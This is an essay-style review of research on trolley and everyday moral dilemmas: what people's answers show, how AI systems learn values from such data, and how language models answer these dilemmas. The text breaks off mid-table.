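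A survey run in 22 countries on six continents in November and December 2020 had 23,929 participants, not counting duplicates and people who failed attention checks. Participants read about leaders who took sides in debates about COVID-19. Three debates concerned instrumental harm: whether to give younger patients priority for ventilators, whether to consider ending lockdown, and whether to make contact-tracing devices compulsory. The other two concerned impartial beneficence: whether a country should send medicine or protective equipment wherever it would do the most good, or keep it for its own citizens.

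Participants then rated their trust in the leader from 1 to 7. The averages below come from the 17,591 people who passed a comprehension check and adjust for their own views on the policy.

| Subject of the debate | Utilitarian leader | Non-utilitarian leader | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instrumental harm | 3.35 | 4.95 | −1.60 |
| Impartial beneficence | 4.51 | 3.98 | +0.53 |

Averaging the two rows gives a loss of about half a point of trust for utilitarian leaders, which badly understates the penalty for endorsing instrumental harm and hides the benefit of endorsing impartial beneficence. This study suggests that utilitarian arguments for sharing vaccines abroad would help a president gain trust, but an adviser who knew only the trolley research might warn against them.

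In a second task, participants voted for one of two leaders to control a group's donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. After a debate about instrumental harm, 28% voted for the utilitarian leader, compared with 60% after a debate about impartial beneficence. Adjusting for demographics and policy views lowered these estimates to 21% and 50%. The utilitarian leader was therefore still at a disadvantage after the instrumental harm debate, but neither leader had an advantage after the impartial beneficence debate. A second planned analysis of the votes also did not meet the study's strict significance threshold, though several further analyses supported the difference between the two kinds of debate.

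The three debates about harm are also fairly different from the footbridge dilemma. Compulsory tracing reduces people's privacy, and a doctor who gives a ventilator to a younger patient doesn't kill the older one. The leaders were anonymous and hypothetical, whereas voters usually know a lot about a real politician. The penalty may not be universal even for ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, judging by the title of a later paper, *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*.

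### One counterexample is enough

Crain (2023) makes a similar complaint about philosophy in *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy*, arguing that trolley problems ignore most of moral life because they concentrate on high-stakes decisions. Crain adds that they leave the decision-maker anonymous, so readers fill in the details and tend to imagine a narrow range of people. They also present each decision as isolated, uninfluenced and fully self-aware, which real decisions seldom are. Heywood and Reed (2023) report in *Off the Rails* that anthropologists have likewise called such thought experiments "thin".

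*In Defense of the Trolley Method* (Stoner and Swartwood, 2025) replies that Crain has misunderstood the purpose of the cases, which philosophers mostly use as counterexamples to particular beliefs. For example, someone who approves of hitting the switch might conclude that it is always permissible to kill one person to save five. But if they judge in the transplant case that the surgeon may not kill a healthy person for organs, they have to give up or revise that principle, even if no surgeon ever faces the choice.

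Stoner and Swartwood compare artificial cases to controlled drug trials. A trial doesn't resemble an ordinary medical appointment, but it produces information that doctors can use in one. Similarly, they argue, an artificial case can correct a belief that someone later applies in everyday life.

One of their examples is Peter Unger's story about Bob, who has put his retirement savings into a Bugatti. A train is about to kill a child, and Bob can save the child only by diverting the train onto a siding, where it will destroy the car. He lets the child die. Nearly everyone condemns him, which is hard to reconcile with the common belief that morality never requires large sacrifices for strangers. This is a trolley-style case about impartial beneficence, so the standard dilemmas' narrow coverage comes from researchers' choice of cases, not from the trolley format.

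Bob's case can refute a "never" claim, but it doesn't settle how much anyone should give to charity. Bob faces one child, once, and knows that the child will die without his help. A donor faces endless appeals, can't be sure the money will help, and knows that others could give instead.

This defence works for philosophers, but it doesn't help psychologists who use the answers to describe a person's morality. Philosophers can refute a general principle with one counterexample, whereas psychologists describing someone's moral outlook need a sample of the situations it applies to. Stoner and Swartwood themselves say that invented cases are not models of real decisions. They call it a "gross abuse" to argue that governments should be able to use torture because it would be right in a far-fetched story about a ticking bomb.

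Anonymous characters also cause more trouble in a questionnaire. Stoner and Swartwood make fun of Crain's objection by giving the transplant surgeon a name, a divorce and student loans, none of which affects the verdict. But they also report that their students sometimes fill in a thinly described case with details that reverse the intended judgment. Such details evidently don't matter much when nearly everyone gives the same answer, but when people disagree, as they do in the dilemmas psychologists prefer, it may be because they imagined different situations.

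### What realistic cases give up

The obvious remedy is to ask about situations people actually face, although realism makes the answers harder to interpret and compare. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* presents the pandemic as an opportunity to ask about such situations.

*How German and Italian Laypeople Reason about Distributive Shortages during COVID-19* reports that participants' most common answer to seven questions about pandemic shortages was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. This answer is hard to interpret, because someone who chooses it may feel torn between two values, know too little to decide or not want to choose. It was especially common on triage and prevention measures, where decisions in practice fall to doctors and policy makers with specialist knowledge. A trolley story, by contrast, gives readers all the facts they are supposed to use, though they may not believe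 them.

Real events also change while researchers study them. Lockdown policies shifted between the planning of the leadership study and its data collection, so Everett and colleagues reran their analysis without the lockdown debate. They also checked the results separately in five countries that already had compulsory contact tracing. Neither check changed the main findings. Hypothetical dilemmas like the footbridge case don't need such checks. Dilemmas based on past events, like those of Körner and Deutsch, don't change during a study, but some participants may already know the outcome.

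Forum posts are about real conflicts, but readers get only the poster's side, and researchers can't change one detail to see whether the verdict changes. This matters because moral considerations may interact. Nguyen and colleagues found that verdicts against the poster used words associated with sanctity more often when a post combined family and money than when it involved only one of them. If considerations combine in unexpected ways, isolating one in a simple story won't show how much it counts elsewhere. The evidence for this is weak, though, since 43% of verdicts contained no words from the study's dictionary of moral terms.

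Yudkin and colleagues avoided the forum's restrictions by asking a representative sample of people about their own experiences, but then everyone described a different event. If Maria worries about a broken promise and Ben about an insult, we can't tell from their answers who is more concerned about honesty.

A compromise would be to write realistic dilemmas about several areas of life and vary one feature at a time, such as how much a stranger gains if someone breaks a promise to a friend. This would keep much of the control of a trolley experiment while covering more of morality, but it would take far more questions. Ten dilemmas in each of five areas, with two versions of each dilemma, would require 100 stories. Even the 48-dilemma set for the CNI model, which focuses on conflicts between norms and consequences, measures individuals only roughly.

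## What can an AI system learn about human values from people's answers?

A popular website can collect millions of answers by asking each visitor about a few stories, instead of asking one participant about a hundred. AI researchers have done this hoping to build systems that act on human values. They fit a model of the preferences that could have produced people's choices, then use it to predict or make decisions in new cases. With millions of answers, researchers can estimate these preferences very precisely, but they can't learn about anything the questions leave out.

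### From crash dilemmas to a voting system

The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website that showed each visitor 13 crashes involving a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two outcomes they preferred in each. In one crash, the car would kill either a group of pedestrians that included a female doctor and a cat, or a group of passengers that included a male executive and a girl.

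Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million of these choices, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that chooses between crashes:

1. **Describe each outcome in numbers.** There are 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 types of character, and how many there are in total.
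2. **Fit a set of weights for each person.** An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features. The probability that someone prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is Φ(score of *x* − score of *z*), where Φ turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a large positive difference into nearly 100%.
3. **Average the weights** across everyone, and choose the outcome with the highest score.

Noothigattu and colleagues call this voting because they proved that, in a model like this, all the common voting rules would rank the outcome with the highest average score first or tied for first. When there were two outcomes, the averaged model agreed with a vote among the 1.3 million fitted models 98.2% of the time. This shows that averaging loses little information, but Noothigattu and colleagues had no way to check whether the fitted models match the people.

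Each person answered about 14 questions, which may be too few to determine 23 weights, because many different sets of weights would usually fit one person's answers equally well. In a simulation with 20 features, models picked the right winner 75% of the time when fitted to 30 answers per voter and 88% of the time when fitted to 100.

Later projects reduced this problem. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2018) predicted Moral Machine choices more accurately by assuming that people's weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help estimate each person's weights. Another team asked a few dozen people involved in a Pittsburgh food charity which organisations should receive donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the fitted models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential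 Decision Making* (2023) again used the Moral Machine data, this time with models of whole countries as the voters, but warned that the results don't justify using such models in real applications.

Even unlimited answers couldn't show how much someone cares about the number of victims as such, because the total is just the sum of the 20 character counts. If we subtract 1 from the weight on the total and add 1 to the weight on every character, all the predictions stay the same. This is harmless if the system only has to choose between similar crashes, but it can mislead anyone who reads the weights as a description of what people value.

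### Different values behind the same choices

The same problem arises in a much simpler model of sacrificial dilemmas:

P(sacrifice) = σ(β × net lives saved − γ)

Here β is concern for numbers and γ is harm aversion. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Killing one person to save five saves a net four lives, so the probability of accepting is σ(4β − γ).

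Suppose that Ines has a β of .5 and a γ of 1, while Jonas has a β of .25 and a γ of 0. For both of them 4β − γ = 1, which gives a probability of 73%. An AI system could watch them answer five-for-one dilemmas forever without finding any difference between them. But they differ in other cases:

| Case | Ines | Jonas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kill one to save five | 73% | 73% |
| Kill one to save two | 38% | 56% |
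| Kill one to save one | 27% | 50% |
| Save four people without harming anyone | 88% | 73% |

Nobody has to be harmed in the last case, so γ has no effect. If the system used Jonas's values when it should have used Ines's, it would leave the four people in that case to die 27% of the time instead of 12%. It would also be almost twice as likely to kill one person to save one other.

Varying the number of lives saved solves this particular problem. The log-odds of accepting, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal β × net lives saved − γ. Ines's log-odds are 1 in the five-for-one case and −1 in the one-for-one case, so saving four more lives raises them by 2, which makes β .5 and γ 1. Process dissociation uses the same idea when it adds dilemmas in which the benefit doesn't justify the harm.

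The solution depends on people believing the story, though. Someone who thinks that pushing the stranger has only a 50% chance of working expects it to save a net 1.5 lives, not 4. The model would wrongly count this doubt as weak concern for the number of lives saved or strong harm aversion.

Varying the numbers also can't reveal values that never affect the choice. Suppose we add two terms to the model, for how much the decision-maker gives up and how far away the people in need are. In the footbridge case the decision-maker gives up nothing and everyone is nearby, so both terms are zero whatever the person's values. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether someone would give a kidney to a stranger or wouldn't even give a dollar. Some sacrificial dilemmas put the decision-maker's own life at risk, but sacrificing the other person usually saves it, so agreeing to do so isn't evidence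 that someone would sacrifice themselves.

A system that learned only from these answers would therefore have to guess how generous people are, how much they themselves would sacrifice, and how much they care about distant strangers. It would treat Farah, who would give away her spare money, just like Greg, who would keep his.

### What an average hides

Suppose 60% of people accept a sacrifice, and an AI developer concludes that people approve of harming a few to help many. Some of the 60% may be like Carl, who cares a lot about the five, and others may be like Emil, who doesn't much mind killing. Some of the other 40% may refuse only because they don't think the plan would work. The average answer combines these reasons, and a system that treats it as a value may apply it in situations where those reasons would lead to different choices. For example, it might recommend harms that Emil would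 accept but Carl would reject.

Callous people are only slightly more likely to accept sacrifices, so they probably don't determine the average. Shared misunderstandings are a bigger danger. If most people doubt the same story, their doubts will skew the average. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless or poorly informed users to cancel out across people, which is true of random mistakes but not of shared ones.

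Always choosing the option with the highest score can also turn a weak preference into a strict policy. If the averaged model assigns a probability of only 51% to sparing the younger of two pedestrians, the system will spare the younger one every time. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should affect who lives. A precise estimate of how people weigh these features doesn't answer that question.

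The share of people who prefer one option also doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it. In a kidney exchange project, Freedman and colleagues used answers from 289 online workers to weight eight types of patient, then used the weights to break ties between equally good sets of matches. Noothigattu and colleagues object that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, saving the young one isn't necessarily worth nine times as much, because nearly everyone may have only a slight preference. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) adds that a single set of weights assumes broad agreement, but the workers' answers varied greatly.

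Even one person's answers to the same question vary over time. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When the choice was controversial, participants changed their answers about 10–18% of the time. Models fitted to different sessions also made significantly different predictions about the same person. Random changes matter less in an average over a million people than in a personal assistant that learns its user's values from one short survey.

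### Better uses in organ allocation

The case for learning from people's choices is strongest when the questions closely resemble the decisions the system will make. For example, someone has to decide who gets a scarce organ, and any rule will give some considerations more weight than others. A survey about those considerations can be useful without revealing a person's whole moral outlook.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people about the results of an allocation system, not about which of two patients should get a heart. In one example, option B would prevent 692 more deaths a year on the waiting list than option A, but people from disadvantaged communities would get 55 fewer transplants. Participants could choose either option or say it was too close to call. Each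 question depended on the earlier answers, so about 40 questions were enough to estimate how much weight a person gave to each of six goals.

The 26 participants gave the most weight to the years of life gained per donor heart (0.37 on average, out of a total of 1) and to survival on the waiting list (0.28). The fitted weights correctly predicted 76% of each person's answers to ten more questions, or 80% excluding answers that were too close to call. Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights to design an allocation policy and tested it on records from 2019. The policy achieved 95% of the best possible result by the participants' own weights, compared with 66% for the current US policy.

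Most of this improvement didn't depend on the exact weights, since giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life achieved 92%. The fitted weights mainly made the policy fairer, raising the transplant rate for people from disadvantaged communities from 61% under that rule to 66%. The participants were members of academic communities, not a sample of patients or the public, and they disagreed a good deal. So the study shows the method is workable, but not that these are the right weights for a national policy.

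A weighted sum may also misrepresent how people decide. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about who should get a kidney. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't express. For example, someone might ignore a patient's drinking up to some level and then count it heavily. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and 17 wanted AI to be used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

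Zilberstein and colleagues tested whether language models could predict people's choices better than a weighted sum by reading their explanations. For the 13 participants who gave explanations, the weighted sum predicted 82% of the answers and the best language model method predicted 79%. A weighted sum can evidently predict choices fairly well even if people don't reason that way. It may be good enough for allocating organs in familiar conditions, but relying on it is riskier in unusual cases, where someone's threshold may matter for the first time.

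Answers can also reveal limits on harm that nearly everyone shares. In each of three easy comparisons in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, at least 99% of answers favoured the same patient, and people almost never changed their minds. Among sacrificial dilemmas, the clearest example is the widespread refusal to kill a healthy person for organs. An AI system could treat this as a prohibition without knowing whether people object because of the victim's rights, the law or the need to trust doctors. It would need the reasons only to decide how far the prohibition extends. Studies that use only high-conflict dilemmas miss this kind of agreement.

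### The dispute over self-driving cars

The Moral Machine used trolley cases about self-driving cars, but it is controversial whether such cases tell us anything about how the cars should behave. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* argues that these dilemmas are too contrived to be useful and shouldn't inform engineering or policy. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that a car could face one, because a car moving slowly enough to choose whom to hit can usually avoid hitting anyone, and a car moving too fast to avoid a crash probably can't control whom it hits.

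Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, describes trolley cases that might actually happen. For example, a bus might swerve into a car's lane on a bridge, so that the car must hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. But his main reply is that trolley cases can be relevant even if they never happen. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles take up no space, which is false of every real gas, but the law still helps to explain how real gases behave. Similarly, a simplified dilemma can show whether some feature of an act matters morally.

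Keeling uses a dilemma to test the view that a self-driving car's main safety goal should be to avoid harm. He takes this to mean that only the amount of harm matters. In his example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. The car can brake and let the motorcyclist kill several pedestrians, or drive into the motorcyclist and save them. If only the amount of harm matters, the car must kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks braking is also permissible, so he concludes that the difference between causing harm and allowing it must matter too.

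This is a good counterexample of the kind that Stoner and Swartwood defend, but it doesn't support the Moral Machine's use of trolley cases. An engineer can't learn from it how much weight the difference between causing and allowing harm should have. A survey might provide an estimate, but it would need to include cases of both and ask about situations that cars really face.

Critics also point out that the outcomes in trolley cases are known, while cars have to act on probabilities. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* describes driving as a sequence of decisions in changing conditions, not a single choice between two deaths. Keeling replies that expected utility weights the value of each outcome by its probability, so we need to know which outcomes are better before probabilities can help. Trolley cases can help us judge the values, and engineers can estimate the probabilities separately.

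People may not think about risk in a way that fits this separation. Nearly everyone accepts ordinary driving, which imposes a small risk of death on many pedestrians, but hardly anyone would accept deliberately running over one chosen pedestrian for the same benefits, even if the expected number of deaths were equal. Keeling's framework can count a deliberate killing as a worse outcome than an accidental death, but a survey in which every death is certain won't show how people want to trade small risks.

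Such trade-offs are common. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that self-driving cars distribute risk among road users even in regular traffic, and that simply braking doesn't avoid the ethical questions this raises. For example, a car that gives a cyclist more room may have to drive closer to an oncoming lorry. This makes the cyclist safer and the car's passengers less safe, although there will probably be no crash. The example suggests that the critics are right that the emergencies are unrealistic, but that Keeling is also right that cars can't avoid trading one person's safety against another's.

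*Of trolleys and self-driving cars* takes a position in between, arguing that the trolley literature is useful because it teaches us to distrust our intuitions about particular crashes and rely on more general judgments. If that is right, collecting millions of intuitions about particular crashes is the wrong way to use trolley cases. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm 2023) still discusses whether the comparison with trolley cases is helpful, so the question remains open among philosophers.

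Some researchers have replaced the emergencies with ordinary driving. For *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy about low-stakes trips, such as taking a child to school or a cat to the vet. The stories varied the driver's character and intentions, whether the driver obeyed traffic rules, and the outcome. All three affected how acceptable the philosophers found the driver's conduct. Whether they leaned towards utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics made no detectable difference to how much each factor affected their judgment, though the questionnaire that measured these leanings wasn't very reliable.

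These stories cover more of what people care about on the road, but they don't translate easily into instructions for a car. The philosophers knew how each trip ended, but a car has to act before the outcome is clear. A driver's character also has no clear equivalent when nobody is driving, unless the car's software takes into account why its passengers are in a hurry. According to NC State's *Ditching the Trolley Problem* (2023), the research group planned to collect answers from thousands of people and use them to create algorithms for self-driving cars. That would make the data more realistic, but developers would still have to decide which judgments a car should follow.

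### Clear cases and everyday cases

Other datasets do not use trolley problems. ETHICS, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, consists mostly of short scenarios with a clear moral answer. Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues described in a 2025 journal article, learned from people's verdicts on a wide range of everyday situations. DailyDilemmas contains 1,360 everyday conflicts, and MoReBench pairs moral dilemmas with experts' descriptions of what good reasoning about each one should consider.

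| Source of data | Typical content | Strength | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral Machine | Unavoidable crashes | Millions of comparable choices | Says little about life outside crashes |
| ETHICS | Clear-cut cases | Shows what most people agree on | Says little about how to settle conflicts |
| Delphi | Everyday situations | Covers many ordinary norms | A verdict doesn't include its reasons |
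| DailyDilemmas | Everyday conflicts between two actions | Covers values such as honesty and privacy | One choice can reflect many values |
| MoReBench | Dilemmas with guides to good reasoning | Includes reasons as well as choices | Experts' reasons may not be the public's |

Clear-cut cases are suited to teaching an AI system basic norms, and they make scoring easy because each has an expected answer. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) uses part of ETHICS and three other datasets to measure how accurately models judge moral scenarios. But a system can learn that lying and cruelty are wrong without learning what to do when telling the truth would be cruel.

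Everyday conflicts are better for this, but the values behind an answer are still hard to identify. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gives an example from DailyDilemmas in which Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. The dataset links disclosure to six values, including honesty, courage and love, and links silence to three, including privacy and independence. If someone thinks Emma should disclose her status, we can't tell which of the six values led to that answer. Researchers could learn more by comparing many dilemmas in which honesty appears alongside different values, just as varying the number of lives separates β from γ.

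Another approach is to study reasons directly. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses 200 dilemmas from MoReBench in an experiment on how people rely on AI advisers. The design requires dilemmas in which two opposed values favour different options, but each value can also be used to argue for the other option. An adviser can then recommend the option a person would choose but justify it with the value they care less about, or recommend the other option and justify it with the value they care more about. Such dilemmas show that an adviser can agree with someone's decision without sharing their values.

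Forcing people to choose between two options can also hide their values. Participants in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) judged dilemmas with either the two original options or those two plus a compromise and a new way of framing the problem. Someone who would always choose a compromise may look strongly committed to one side if no compromise is offered.

### Do the fitted values apply elsewhere?

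The most direct test would be to fit a model to people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas and use it to predict the same people's other decisions, such as those about donating, keeping promises or allocating medicine. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Without such a test, developers have little basis for assuming that values learned from dilemmas apply to other decisions.

Simpson found a link between people's concern for outcomes and their generosity in a public goods game. Dickinson cites earlier work with David Masclet in which answers to hypothetical trolley dilemmas predicted antisocial behaviour with real consequences in a different task. These studies suggest that the answers contain some information about other behaviour, but a correlation between two tasks doesn't show that a model fitted to one can make good decisions in the other.

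In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) tested whether what a model learns from games transfers to dilemmas. They trained two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 400 examples each of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. One copy learned to maximise its own payoff. The other learned to give equal weight to its own payoff and to the payoff it would get if the other player acted the same way, an idea taken from Kant.

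Lu and colleagues then asked both copies whether a self-driving car should kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians. Each said yes in all 200 runs. But the copies differed when they imagined buying a car that would save the most lives. With a family member on board, the self-interested copy rated its willingness to buy the car at 20 out of 100, compared with 66 for the Kantian copy. With a coworker on board, the self-interested copy's rating was 88 and the Kantian copy's was 67.

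Like Ines and Jonas, the two copies gave the same answers to one dilemma but differed in another decision. But the original GPT-4o also always chose to save the pedestrians, so the copies may have kept this answer from their earlier training. The self-interested copy's choices are also hard to interpret. With a family member on board, it gave a 0 to a car that would protect its passengers at all costs, which is unexpected if it wanted to protect itself and its family.

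## What do a language model's own answers show about its values?

Researchers also put sacrificial dilemmas to existing language models and treat the answers as evidence of the models' own values. If a model answers that pushing the stranger is wrong, inferring a value from that answer takes the same steps as it did with Maria. The value could be a stable tendency, with no feelings involved, that shapes what the model does in many situations, including ones that look nothing like a trolley problem.

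But a model's answers can mislead in ways that Maria's mostly can't. The model's training text includes the famous dilemmas and decades of commentary on them. A famous dilemma may also reveal that the conversation is a test. And a model has no life, savings or family to lose, so it gives up nothing by answering nobly.

### Familiar stories

In *A moral Turing test*, researchers gave Greene's scenarios to 30 people and to two early OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 davinci-002 and davinci-003. Like people, the models approved of impersonal sacrifices more readily than personal ones. But a model could reproduce this pattern by repeating text from its training data, since Greene and colleagues' study appeared in 2001 and many later articles describe the answer most people give to each case.

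One way to check whether a model is recalling an answer from its training data is to write new stories. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a crash scenario that was unlikely to be in that data, and the models still blamed driverless cars more than human drivers, as people tend to do. The models were probably not recalling an answer to that story, though they may have picked up the general tendency from similar texts.

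A language model's answer can be evidence of its values even if the model learned it from texts, since people also learn their morals from others. It matters more whether the answer depends on the morally relevant details. Suppose the footbridge story said that the trolley had already stopped, so pushing the stranger would save nobody. A model that still weighed one life against five would be repeating familiar discussions of the dilemma instead of responding to the story.

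Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact dilemmas that earlier studies had given to people. Both models switched between "utilitarian" and "deontological" answers from one scenario to the next. Sometimes a model declined to answer, saying that an AI has no moral preferences. The researchers then sent a standard follow-up asking it to choose one of the options. This makes the results comparable with human data, but the recorded choice partly reflects the pressure to make one.

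### Nothing to lose

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, on 27 scenarios from Absurd Trolley Problems, a website where visitors vote on increasingly silly dilemmas. In one scenario, the decision-maker can save five people only by dying in their place. Every model chose to die, compared with 38% of 13.8 million visitor votes. (The paper's text gives the human figure as 82%, but the 38% comes from its table of votes, and its comparison of models with people also reports that most people refused.) Every model also chose to give up its life savings to save five people, compared with 57% of human votes.

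This evidence doesn't show that the models are more altruistic than people. "I would sacrifice myself" is what a decent character says in such a story, and a model can produce the sentence without giving anything up. The visitors weren't risking anything either, but they have lives and savings and can imagine losing them.

### Answers that depend on the question

Ding and colleagues repeated every scenario under ten instructions. One specified no moral outlook, and the other nine told the model to answer as an ethics expert guided by a particular outlook. On average, the models agreed to act in 66% of scenarios with no outlook specified, 82% under utilitarianism and 31% under family loyalty.

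Much of this spread shows only that the models follow instructions to adopt an outlook. Agreeing to act also isn't always the "utilitarian" answer, because some of the 27 scenarios involve paying a bribe or killing a stranger to save a best friend. The result with no outlook specified is better evidence about the models themselves. Even the best-matching models agreed with the human majority in only 59% of scenarios, compared with about 50% expected by chance. However, that majority came from visitors to a comic website, so it is a doubtful standard.

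Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave Moral Machine crash scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and found that they broadly shared people's preferences for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that even a small change, such as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", can change models' answers to such questions. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". That seems right for fine comparisons between models, though a preference that persisted across many changes of label and order would be harder to dismiss.

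Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) conducted the best-known study of wording, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 13 moral dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1-Instruct and 285 Americans, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The models favoured doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. People also have this tendency, called omission bias.

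The models also tended to answer "no" no matter how the researchers phrased the question. In one of the studies, Cheung and colleagues took everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and asked whether someone was wrong to do something and whether they would be wrong not to do it. 404 Media reports that the gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

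Researchers can easily mistake a bias of this kind for a moral view. Suppose a model answers "yes" 35% of the time to "Should I push him?" and also 35% of the time to "Should I leave him alone?" A researcher who asks only the first question will conclude that the model favours pushing 35% of the time, while one who asks only the second will conclude that it favours pushing 65% of the time. Averaging the two results gives 50%, which is a better estimate, but most sacrificial dilemmas include only the question about the act.

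Cheung and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot showed both biases. The version with only its initial training on text didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. So the biases probably come from training a model to behave as users and companies think a chatbot should. That training could also produce real values, but a tendency to answer "no" to both a question and its opposite isn't a value.

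### What a forced choice hides

Ding and colleagues told their models that they had to answer, but Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) let one small model answer freely in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*. They wrote 31 versions of the trolley case, always with five lives against one, and varied either how the decision-maker could divert the trolley or who the people were. The model recommended intervening in 19 versions and not intervening in one. In the other 11, where a yes-or-no format would have produced a verdict, it gave no definite recommendation, often setting out the utilitarian argument and then adding that the decision depends on one's values.

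The model's one refusal came when five wealthy people were in danger and the person on the other track was homeless. When the groups were swapped, it recommended pulling the lever. Dasdan and colleagues kept only one response to each version, so the difference may be due to chance rather than sympathy for the poor.

They also examined the model's neurons (small computing units in the network) with a tool that describes what each one tends to respond to. About 5% of the neurons that the tool listed had descriptions related to ethics. In the trolley versions, the most active ethics-related neuron typically ranked third in the list of most active neurons, compared with ninth for a mixed set of other dilemmas, policy questions and questions about ethics.

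Dasdan and colleagues rightly reject both the conclusion that ethics plays only a 5% part in the model's answers and the conclusion that it plays a leading part in trolley cases. A neuron that responds to medical terms may carry morally relevant information, and a very active "ethics" neuron may have no effect on the verdict. To find out what drives the answer, researchers have to change the activity of particular neurons and see whether the answer changes. Dasdan and colleagues didn't do this, though they describe other recent studies that did.

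### Models on the Oxford scale

Scales that measure more than one tendency give more information about a model's values. In 2022, *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* applied the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to Delphi, the model trained on everyday moral verdicts. The paper turned each statement into a pair of opposite acts, such as sacrificing a leg to save a life and refusing to, and compared Delphi's verdicts on the two instead of asking for ratings.

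*The Greatest Good Benchmark* gave the scale to 15 models. To reduce the effects of wording, it used six versions of the instructions, some of which reversed the rating scale, and asked for each rating ten times per version. Five of the 30 averages varied too much to interpret. Here are some of the others:

| Respondent | Impartial beneficence (1–7) | Instrumental harm (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
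| Average person | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

Ten of the 11 models with a usable average for instrumental harm scored below the average person, and 11 of the 14 with a usable average for impartial beneficence scored above. The typical model answers somewhat like Hana, who would give away her spare money but refuses nearly every sacrifice. A general habit of agreeing can't explain this, because it would raise both scores. The models also gave similar answers to 90 new statements, which GPT-4 wrote and three experts checked, so they weren't just recalling the published items.

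The high scores for impartial beneficence come mostly from smaller models, though. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at or slightly below the human average.

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* shows that models' average scores on the two halves differ. People score about the same on both halves on average, but Kahane and colleagues found that a person's score on one half only weakly predicts their score on the other. Across the 11 models that have both scores, the correlation is about 0.3, which lies between the general public's 0.14 and the moral philosophers' 0.75. But with only 11 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.8, so we can't tell whether models are more like the public or the philosophers in this respect. Related models also share training methods and data, which makes them even less informative than 11 unrelated people.

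### Models in the CNI model

In *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, Wu and Deng (2025) gave three models the 48 dilemmas of the CNI set (12 stories in four versions each). The upper part of the table shows how often each model accepted the proposed act, and the lower part gives estimates for consequences, norms and inaction.

| | Qwen-1.5-14B | Llama3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
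| Norm forbids acting, benefits larger | 0% | 9% | 67% |
| Norm forbids acting, costs larger | 0% | 8% | 58% |
| Norm requires acting, benefits larger | 42% | 75% | 75% |
| Norm requires acting, costs larger | 58% | 58% | 92% |
| *C* (consequences) | .00 | .05 | .00 |
| *N* (norms) | .50 | .61 | .21 |
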